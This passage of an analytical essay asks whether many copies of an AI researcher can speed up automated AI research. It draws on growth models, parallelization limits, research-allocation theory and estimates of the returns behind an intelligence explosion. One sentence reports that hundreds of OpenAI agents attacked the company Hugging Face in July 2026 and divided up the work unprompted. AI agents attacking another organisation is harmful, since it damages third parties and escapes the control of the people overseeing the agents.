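Even with a low $\lambda$, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. If $\lambda$ were 0.3, a billion researchers would make progress about 500 times as fast as one, and adding more would speed it up further. To show why this is implausible, Trammell imagines a factory whose engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply or quickly. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds before productivity rises at all.

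Trammell therefore adds another input to the growth model, which he calls *parallelization technology*. It consists of whatever allows researchers to divide their work, carry it out, coordinate it and put it back together. The research input that counts is either the raw supply of research or the amount that this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If $P$ is the number of researchers that a field can use at its present level of parallelization technology, the idea fits into the growth model as

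$$\dot{A} = \left[\min(L, P)\right]^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The ceiling $P$ has no effect while $L$ is below it, but once $L$ reaches $P$, another researcher adds nothing. Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell also gives the example of agent teams, a system from the AI company Anthropic that coordinates many agents so that one project can use more computing power at a time.

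Part of the ceiling comes from *serial depth*, meaning the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments side by side, but it needs technological advances, such as faster chips, to shorten each experiment. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the size of this limit. If a fraction $s$ of a job has to be done in sequence, $N$ workers can speed up the job by at most

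$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of a job is sequential, a hundred workers finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies this law to AI-assisted work, treats the novel part of a task as the sequential part. It also mentions Gustafson's law, the counterpoint that people can use extra workers to take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner. A laboratory can do this by starting more projects, if it has enough good ones.

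The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination. Trammell argues that a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and integrate their findings. Under Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* extends to teams of people and AI systems, the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950.

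Trammell also points out that a laboratory could not avoid these problems by using more chips to try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) has $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions even if each parameter can take only two values. A machine that stored them all with today's technology would be far too big for light to have crossed it since the universe began.

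Only the coordination part of the ceiling involves copies repeating each other. A thousand copies with different ideas could still have to wait for the same slow training run. Faster chips would shorten that wait but wouldn't stop copies from having the same idea. If extra agents stopped helping, a laboratory would need to know whether the cause was repetition or waiting before it could fix the problem.

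### Three cases for growth

Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares to population growth. Without these gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed population cannot produce exponential growth. Under Trammell's ceiling, the field must also be able to use the additional researchers.

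He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research grows, the ceiling does not matter, and the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than the research supply grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

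To compare these cases, suppose a tenfold advance in technology lets a firm run 100 times as many AI researchers on the same computers. Ideas have also become harder to find, so the firm now needs ten times as many usable researchers to keep the same percentage growth rate. Assume the firm was already at the ceiling before the advance, and that growth is proportional to the number of researchers it can use.

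| Increase in the number of usable researchers | New percentage growth rate, compared with the old one | Result if this continues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times as high | Explosion at the usual pace |
| 32 times | 3.2 times as high | Slower explosion |
| 10 times | The same | Steady exponential growth |

The firm has 100 times as many researchers in every row. In the bottom row it can use only a tenth of them, and the rest make no difference. A forecast based only on the number of researchers would always predict the top row.

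Trammell expects that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and he does not claim that the bottom row is the likely one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than difficulties in using them. He says economists and AI researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. Raising it is a research problem with the same limits as any other, so a firm cannot assume that its extra researchers will quickly remove it.

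He also grants that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights (a model's learned parameters) and the same context, and they can share code, experiment logs and results without years of education. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a lot at once. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human teams through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and continual learning (learning while a system is in use).

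Copies that start with the same weights and context understand each other's work easily, but they are also most likely to choose the same project. Training them to differ might make it harder for them to work together. A shared list of who is doing what would reduce this trade-off by letting copies avoid overlap without having to think differently, though it would not give them an approach that none of them would have considered.

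### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, makes a similar argument from practice in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks AI systems are already improving the process that produces them, but he expects more loss and repetition as companies put more computing power and agents on a problem. He writes that a company with 10,000 remote workers in a data centre will find it almost impossible to direct them all at one problem. Current models are so similar that they draw on the same set of solutions, and human supervision limits them further. He predicts that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

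According to Lambert, a researcher gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to running three or four agents, but only a few people can get more out of 30 or 40. He doubts that many people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day, and he expects AI models to have the same difficulty soon.

This story is mostly about the person in charge. A researcher who runs out of tasks may lack good problems, or may only lack the time to think of them and describe them. In the second case, an AI system that wrote the task list could keep many more agents busy. Lambert offers no measurements that would show which explanation is right, and his claim that models will soon have the same trouble is a prediction. His point about similarity supports the case against copies better, because it would still apply if no human were involved.

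OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, counts against his claim that nobody could direct 10,000 workers at one problem. By Naam's account, OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents solved it together in an 88-hour run. The agents also may not have chosen their tasks independently. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Agents that can do this should cover more projects than they would by choosing at random, although the article warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink.

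Naam replies that the number of agents in a run shows how many AI researchers OpenAI used, but not how much the additional ones contributed. A thousand agents might have solved the same problem a little later, or never solved it. He thinks extra agents are good at getting through many problems faster but much less good at making harder problems solvable. He interprets the experiments with larger teams as showing that each tenfold increase in agents brings at best the same gain on hard problems as the last. Such returns are worse than any constant $\lambda$ above zero. He argues that they could not sustain runaway self-improvement if each doubling of software efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the one before.

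## The view that planned allocation keeps extra agents useful

Human researchers mostly choose their own problems. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010), they respond to grants, prizes, prestige and one another's findings, and these signals lead them to divide up a field without anybody planning it. Their work may therefore overlap more because of how they choose problems than because good problems are scarce. A company that owns every copy of an AI researcher can choose for them, and it gains nothing when two copies race to solve the same problem. If it chooses well, the hundredth copy could still do useful work.

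### Peirce's rule

In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a short note giving a rule for dividing a fixed amount of money, time and energy among several investigations. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes it as one of the first applications of marginal utility, the value of one more unit of something, to any subject. Wible's *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (1994) makes a case that the note was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

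Peirce's answer was that the last unit of effort should bring the same benefit in every investigation. If it brings more in one than in another, moving some effort across raises the total. Let $V_i(n_i)$ be the expected value of the results on problem $i$ when $n_i$ equally costly researchers work on it, and let $V_i'$ be the gain from a little more effort there. The best allocation then satisfies

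$$V_1'(n_1) = V_2'(n_2) = V_3'(n_3) = \dots$$

for every problem that has any researchers at all.

In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce describes a procedure in which a planner begins with the most rewarding study and continues until it is no more rewarding than starting another. The planner then carries on both, keeping their returns equal, until a third becomes worth starting. The planner starts a new study only because returns on the old ones have fallen, so the marginal project gets worse as the budget grows, even when the planner makes no mistakes.

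Peirce expected this decline. He contrasted William Wollaston, who made great chemical discoveries using a few test tubes on a tea tray, with the thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own day, whose results were far less interesting. He later advised that new money should go mainly into new fields, because they would probably be more productive and stay productive longer. His own worked application was a more modest calculation of how to divide an experimenter's time between swinging a pendulum with its heavy end up and with its heavy end down.

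He also warned that the theory assumes researchers want to find the truth, and that when they want personal distinction instead, "the economics of the problem are entirely different".

### Why rivals crowd together

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all use crystallography because they agree it gives any one chemist the better chance, and they have not yet found the structure. Although each choice was sensible, the group neglected a method that might have worked. Copies of one AI model would be prone to the same failure if each decided separately which method looked best.

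Kitcher then asks what a philosopher-monarch with complete control over the scientists would do. Suppose that $n$ workers using method $i$ succeed with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers realise that chance. If at most one of the two methods can work, the monarch should assign this many of the $N$ workers to the better one:

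$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

For example, with ten chemists, $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.3$, the formula assigns about six chemists to the better method and four to the other. This split gives them a 71% chance of finding the structure, compared with 57% if all ten use the better method.

The second term in the formula does not depend on $N$. Everyone in a small group should work on the better method, but a very large group should split almost evenly, even if one method is twice as promising as the other. A company with thousands of copies has much more reason to back unfashionable methods than a laboratory with three people.

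Ambition can lead scientists to divide themselves between methods somewhat as the monarch would. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, crowding reduces each person's chance, so some scientists will prefer the less popular method. Kitcher shows that when methods respond quickly to effort, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to $p_1$ and $p_2$. In the example, where the methods respond more slowly, eight of the ten chemists would settle on the better one. They would have a 68% chance of finding the structure, compared with 71% under the monarch's allocation and 57% if they all followed the best evidence.

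But prize-seekers still crowd too heavily into the same problems, as firms do in a patent race, because part of the reward each newcomer expects would otherwise have gone to someone else. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani find that, in a standard model of innovation, this draws too many researchers into high-value areas and leaves too few in the rest.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two other distortions. Firms race for easy but less valuable discoveries, and they choose difficult inventions from which they can keep a larger share of the benefits. Rivals can also see many of the same opportunities because, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out, both the problems and the possible ways of attacking them are often public knowledge. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that competition may therefore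 produce more duplication than uncertainty justifies.

An owner of many copies of an AI model does not care which copy gets the credit. Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't be tempted to leave a laboratory and found a competitor, and that some growth models suggest their staying would greatly help technological development.

The owner of a thousand copies can also move as many of them at once as a new method needs. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, so nobody gains by switching alone, and everybody stays where they are. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team to the new method.

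This control stops at the edge of the company, however, and each company will still prefer inventions that it can profit from.

### Ten agents and two problems

An invented example puts a size on these effects. Problem A is worth 100, and each agent that works on it has an independent 30% chance of solving it. Problem B is worth 60, with a 20% chance per agent. A second solution to the same problem adds nothing. If $n$ of ten agents work on A and the rest on B, the expected value is

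$$100\,(1-0.7^{n}) + 60\,(1-0.8^{10-n})$$

Peirce's procedure gives the best split. The first three agents go to A, where they add 30, 21 and 14.7. The fourth would add only 10.3 on A but 12 as the first agent on B, so it goes to B. Continuing in this way puts six agents on A and four on B.

The next table compares this plan with other ways of choosing. In the rows with rivals, every agent working on a solved problem has an equal chance of the reward.

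| Who decides | Agents on A | Agents on B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent takes the most promising problem | 10 | 0 | 97 |
| Ten rivals, each seeking its own reward | 8 | 2 | 116 |
| Two rival companies with five agents each | 7 | 3 | 121 |
| One owner | 6 | 4 | 124 |

The ten rivals settle with eight on A and two on B because neither agent on B would gain by leaving. Each expects 10.8 there and would expect 10.7 after joining A. The group's total would be higher if one agent moved from A to B, since the eighth agent on A adds 2.5 but would add 7.7 on B.

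A single owner does only about 7% better than the rivals. Even assigning each agent by coin toss would give an expected value of 119. Most of the gain in this example comes from not sending every agent to the same problem, rather than from finding the exact optimum. Planning should be worth more when there are many problems, because random choices then leave many of them with no agents.

Planned allocation also slows the decline in what each extra agent adds, but doesn't stop it. The tenth agent adds about 5 under the best split, compared with about 1 if all ten work on A. That is still far less than the 30 the first agent adds. With twenty agents under the best split, the second ten together add 27, and the twentieth adds only 1.3.

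More good problems would raise the tenth agent's contribution, which further planning cannot do. If there were a third problem just like B, that agent would contribute 7.7 instead of 5.

### Several paths at once

The best split still assigns six agents to the same problem, because any of them may fail. The economist Richard Nelson studied this kind of deliberate repetition at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His paper *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) concludes that parallel projects make most sense when they seek a large advance, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. AI research meets the last condition whenever a laboratory can test an idea on a small model before paying for a large one.

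Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* works through an example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. The air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force tests one or more prototypes and completes the best. In the last column of the table, each month of waiting costs $1 million.

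| Prototypes at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype pays for itself because it often saves the air force from completing a bad design. The third is worth its price only because it saves time, and the fourth isn't worth it. Nelson's example therefore supports some repetition, but only up to three prototypes.

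Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper alternative. The air force could test one prototype and build another only if the first fell short. With up to three prototypes built one at a time, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

Combining parallel and successive projects may be better than using either approach alone. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the firm wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The firm saves money by starting small, with 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 projects in successive periods, and stopping at the first success. Scherer found that the total number of projects mattered much more to profit than their exact timing.

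The same trade-off applies to the ten agents. If all of them start at once, the expected value is 124. If the owner instead sends three agents to A and two to B, waits for the results, and then assigns the other five to whatever remains unsolved, the expected value rises to about 134. Sending one agent at a time, to A until it is solved and then to B, would give about 141, but could take ten times as long.

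An owner therefore loses some value by using all its copies immediately, even if it divides them perfectly. Running them in shorter rounds recovers part of that loss if results arrive quickly and the owner reassigns copies when they do.

### Which option to try first

Nelson's prototypes all looked equally promising at the start, but real options differ in cost, delay and chance of success. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for investigating such options. In his model, a searcher named Pandora faces closed boxes. She pays to open each one, may have to wait for its contents, and in the end keeps only the best reward she has found.

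In one of Weitzman's examples, a firm wants a cheaper production process. It can develop two technologies but will use only one, and the interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

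The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has a higher average reward. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for alpha; otherwise, it can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains the intuition that opening the riskier box first can give the searcher more information about what to do next.

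Weitzman summarises each box by its *reservation value*, which he calls a reservation price. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If $c$ is the cost of opening the box, $x$ its uncertain reward and $z$ its reservation value, and there is no delay, then

$$c = E[\max(x-z,\,0)]$$

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box improves on $z$, counting a reward below $z$ as no improvement. Pandora should open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once she has found a reward that exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. With delay and interest included, omega's reservation value is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8.

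The size and probability of a box's good outcomes affect its reservation value, but bad outcomes don't lower it, because the searcher can always use something else. A planner who ranked projects by average value would therefore leave many risky ones until too late.

Extra copies make the order less important. A company with enough of them could develop alpha and omega at the same time, which would be worth about 55.9, only 0.4 less than the best sequence. It would finish after two periods, while the sequence would probably take three. If the company could develop only one project, it should choose alpha, even though omega is the better one to try first when it can develop both.

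Weitzman acknowledges that his rule does not cover parallel search or options whose results give information about one another, both of which are common in research. He still thought something like the rule should be part of a good sequential plan. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values remain the right guide for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search.

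### When experiments are scarce

In all these examples, a planner with more researchers can start more attempts. AI laboratories may instead have plenty of agents and too few chips, as the researchers Forethought interviewed expected. If there is only enough computing power for ten experiments, an eleventh agent cannot start a project, but it can still write a proposal that may replace a weaker one.

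Suppose every agent writes one proposal, and the proposals' values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The laboratory runs the best ten if the agents can tell exactly how good each proposal is, and ten picked at random if they can't tell at all.

| Agents | Total value with perfect screening | Total value with no screening ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 33 | 10 |
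| 1,000 | 56 | 10 |

With perfect screening, the hundredth agent adds 0.1, a tenth of what each of the first ten contributes on average, even though it never runs an experiment of its own. In the other case it adds nothing. When experiments are scarce, the value of an extra agent depends on how well agents can judge ideas without testing them.

Agents could also design experiments more carefully, or get the same information from smaller ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far this kind of thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computing power to labour when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. If it is above 1, more researchers can make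 up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and at 0 firms need the two in fixed proportions.

Their two estimates point in opposite directions. They got 2.58 when they measured research input by raw computing power, and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments a firm could run near the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but its difference from zero is well within the margin of error.

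The difference comes from prices. Computing power became cheaper while wages stayed roughly constant, and firms used more computing power per researcher, which suggests that one can replace the other. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full scale became more expensive. Firms still spent a larger share of their research budgets on computing power, which is what we would expect if they needed those experiments.

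The gap greatly affects how much extra copies contribute. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important and a laboratory then gets ten times as many equally able researchers but no more chips. Its effective research input rises about 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is 0.

Whitfill and Wu prefer the estimate based on large experiments, and conclude that computing power could be a major bottleneck. They put little weight on this result because they had to guess much of the data. For example, they assumed that every firm's research computing was a fixed multiple of its training computing, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A commenter calculated that their method implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research computing, when it had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error would not bias the estimate if unrelated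 to prices, but agreed that it should make people less certain.

Neither figure is enough to determine how useful additional AI agents would be. The data cover a period when people did almost all the research, and the model assumes all labour is equally skilled. An agent with much better judgement about which experiments to run might save more computing power than the same amount of extra human labour did. Better algorithms could also let the experiments use less computing power. But if the value of some ideas can only be seen at full scale, screening cannot replace the large experiments, and most of a thousand copies would have little to do.

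### What the planner has to know

Kitcher's monarch judges the merits of theories without error, but a real planner has to estimate them. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of a research project led by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, compares research to a landscape whose shape scientists learn only by exploring it.

The atomic bomb project shows how unstable expert rankings can be. In 1942 the US authorities backed five ways of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was one of the methods that looked best in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. The project could continue because they had also funded the alternatives.

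Spreading effort gives the ten agents similar protection against a bad ranking of known problems, but not against missing the better problem. If their owner ranks the two problems in the wrong order and puts four agents on A and six on B, the expected value falls only from 124 to 120. If the owner never thinks of A, all ten work on B and the expected value is 54, less than half of 124.

Ranking errors do more damage when a laboratory has many proposals and can try only a few. For example, a laboratory might have a thousand proposals, whose quality follows a normal distribution, and be able to try ten. Each judge's errors are typically twice as large as the real differences between proposals. The table shows the average quality of the chosen proposals, in standard deviations above the mean.

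| Who ranks the proposals | Average quality of the ten chosen |
|---|---|
| One copy | 1.2 |
| 100 copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 100 judges whose errors are independent | 2.6 |

A hundred copies that make nearly the same mistakes choose proposals barely better than one copy does. This seriously weakens the case for using spare copies to screen proposals. The laboratory would gain much more from judges with different training, or from cheap experiments that correct the copies' estimates.

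Central control also helps early mistakes spread. Suppose one method works 60% of the time and another 50%. After ten trials of each, the worse method has the better record about a quarter of the time. If every researcher follows the results when this happens, the better method gets no more trials and nobody discovers the mistake.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. When the scientists communicated less or held their initial beliefs more stubbornly, both methods stayed in use longer. The community then took longer to settle on one method but was more likely to settle on the better one. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models by Zollman, Kitcher and others, traces many of the benefits of dividing research to differences among the researchers. Kitcher's historical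 example is continental drift, which a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing in the 1920s and 1930s even though the geophysical evidence seemed to rule it out.

An owner can reproduce some of this stubbornness by reserving, say, a tenth of its copies for methods that the other copies have rejected, and telling them to continue for a fixed time whatever the early results. The copies do not have to believe in the methods, so the owner does not need to find a researcher as stubborn as du Toit.

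But the owner still has to know which rejected methods are worth assigning copies to, and nobody sees what an abandoned project would have found. Public policy has the same problem. Bryan and Lemus show that correcting the direction of research requires knowing the properties of inventions that firms could have made but did not, and that patents and prizes may fail for this reason. Owning all the researchers removes the conflict of interest between them but does not provide that knowledge.

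## The view that progress renews the supply of good problems

Portfolio allocation spreads researchers over the problems a company already knows about, but it doesn't create new ones. The most optimistic view of extra copies is that research itself creates new problems. People who hold this view can accept that the hundredth copy gets a worse problem than the first. They expect discoveries and better AI models to keep adding good problems, and the number of AI researchers to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

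### Discoveries that lead to new problems

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models how research can renew its own supply of ideas to explore. In the model, researchers create new ideas by combining pairs of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. They can pair each new idea with every earlier one, so the number of untried pairs can grow even as researchers work through them.

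Suppose a field starts with 20 ideas, which form 190 pairs, and one pair in ten yields a useful new idea. Once researchers have tested every pair, they have 19 new ideas and 551 untried pairs. Testing those leaves them with 3,630 more untried pairs. If each copy of an AI researcher tests one pair, the field can employ 190 copies in the first round and 3,630 in the third, and the last copy in each round has as good a chance of finding a useful idea as the first. Cheap AI researchers would ease the limit on growth in Weitzman's model, where combinations never run out and growth eventually depends on how many possible ideas people can afford to develop.

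However, this example depends heavily on the share of pairs that work. If only one in a hundred of the 551 does, the third round has about 230 new pairs instead of 3,630.

An advance can make later ones easier by suggesting new combinations, or harder by using up an easy idea. The fishing-out exponent $\beta$ in the growth model measures the net effect. The positive values that economists find in most industries therefore don't refute Weitzman's mechanism, but they imply that new problems have not fully made up for the ones researchers used up, so something else has to drive any acceleration.

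### Problems that only a better model finds easy

A more capable researcher may find good problems where everyone else thinks none are left. In a debate with Tom Davidson of Forethought about his work on the intelligence explosion, one reader objected that his model treats a smarter AI system as if it were a larger number of ordinary ones. The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. This person would approach problems from a new direction and might easily make many discoveries that nobody else could. Past diminishing returns among ordinary researchers would then be a poor guide to how productive that person's first year of work would be. The same could happen each time a new model became the most intelligent researcher in the world.

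Davidson agreed that smarter AI would probably drive most of the progress. A company with huge numbers of copies might gain little from adding more. His model nevertheless converts ability into an equivalent number of researchers. For illustration, he supposed that either raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation or tripling their number would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that each further standard deviation would have the same effect. On these assumptions, a genius who makes progress ten times as fast is worth about 500 ordinary researchers.

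He accepts that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could match the genius. The model also assumes that extra copies never stop helping, which he considers extremely unrealistic for literal copies. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel, since most of the model's "copies" stand for greater ability. In his illustration, tripling the researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.37. So someone can expect rapid acceleration and still think that adding another copy of the same model speeds up progress much less than proportionally.

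Davidson is unsure how much greater ability helps. His preferred settings imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. When he recalculated the figure from a survey of laboratory researchers and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, he got 1.5. He raised this to 2.2 after a reader pointed out that he had used the wrong survey number. He concluded that he might have given ability too much weight, but noted that the true figure could be higher than 2.2 because Greenblatt's estimate assumed that companies would spend some of the gain on more copies and faster thinking. Davidson also thought returns might be higher above the human range, where nobody has yet taken the easy problems. He suggested testing this by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, instead of with an average one.

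I would expect some effect of this kind, but nobody has measured how large it is.

 

The argument also applies to new models, not to more copies of the current one. All copies of a new model find the same new problems easy, so they start to use them up together. In the apple-picking model, a new AI model is a one-time increase in the agents' reach. The usefulness of later copies therefore depends on how often a better model arrives. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If the copies use up the new problems in a week, they may spend the rest of that time on poor ones, unless the company can improve the model without retraining it.

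### How a growing workforce can outrun harder problems

Even if neither mechanism fully refills the list, better software can speed up research because it also supplies more researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that research is fully automated and that the effective number of researchers is proportional to the level of technology, so that $L = kA$ for some constant $k$. The second assumption is straightforward if better software makes each copy of an AI researcher cheaper to run. If it makes the copies more capable instead, the formula counts their greater ability as extra researchers, which Chan and colleagues call a potentially questionable assumption.

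Substituting $kA$ for $L$ in the growth model and dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When technology doubles, the number of researchers also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. The remaining problems are harder, which divides it by $2^{\beta}$. Growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, exceed 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

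Economists can estimate $r$ without knowing either exponent. If technology grows at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce expands, the extra researchers must exactly offset the harder problems. That requires $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, where $g_L$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of research labour and technology, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

For example, if software efficiency doubles every six months while the workforce doubles once a year, $r$ is 2.

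Chan and colleagues show how quickly progress might accelerate, using a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That $\lambda$ is unusually high. Both *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rule out values above 1, on the expectation that researchers working in parallel will get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and $r$ stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years instead of 17 months.

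The formula also assumes that better software immediately produces better researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed minimum time, progress can still accelerate, but it cannot become infinitely fast at a finite date.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of the research workforce. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For the game of Go, it doubled every four months. For language models, they estimated a doubling time of about six months for both training and running a model, based on an estimate of eight months for training and an informal one of 3.6 months for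 the cost of running a model. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put $r$ above 1.

Their evidence on algorithms outside AI was less encouraging. For problems with very large datasets, nearly half the classes of algorithm had barely improved in efficiency in several decades.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden returned to the question that August in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They adjusted the historical evidence for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter, and put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. From this they estimated about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation. That figure follows almost entirely from the range they chose, because about 58% of the range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used. They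 also estimated a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. They wrote that they had little confidence in the specific numbers.

*Efficiency vs Capability* compares these results with Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess, two of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and a new estimate of its own.

| Estimate by | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
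|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Software efficiency and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

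Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates also differ in how they treat computing power. If a company's stock of chips stays fixed, doubling its researchers does not double its total research input. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of that input at AI laboratories. In the simple model they use to correct for this, only the remaining third grows with the number of AI researchers, so their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

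*Efficiency vs Capability* adds the condition that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, because cheaper copies cannot sustain an acceleration if some essential tasks still need people. In the paper's simulations, returns on the efficiency side exceed 1 in 56% of cases, and both conditions hold in 49%. The paper does not treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

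### Help from other fields

A field with an $r$ below 1 can still accelerate if discoveries in other fields make its research more productive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors with these spillovers, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

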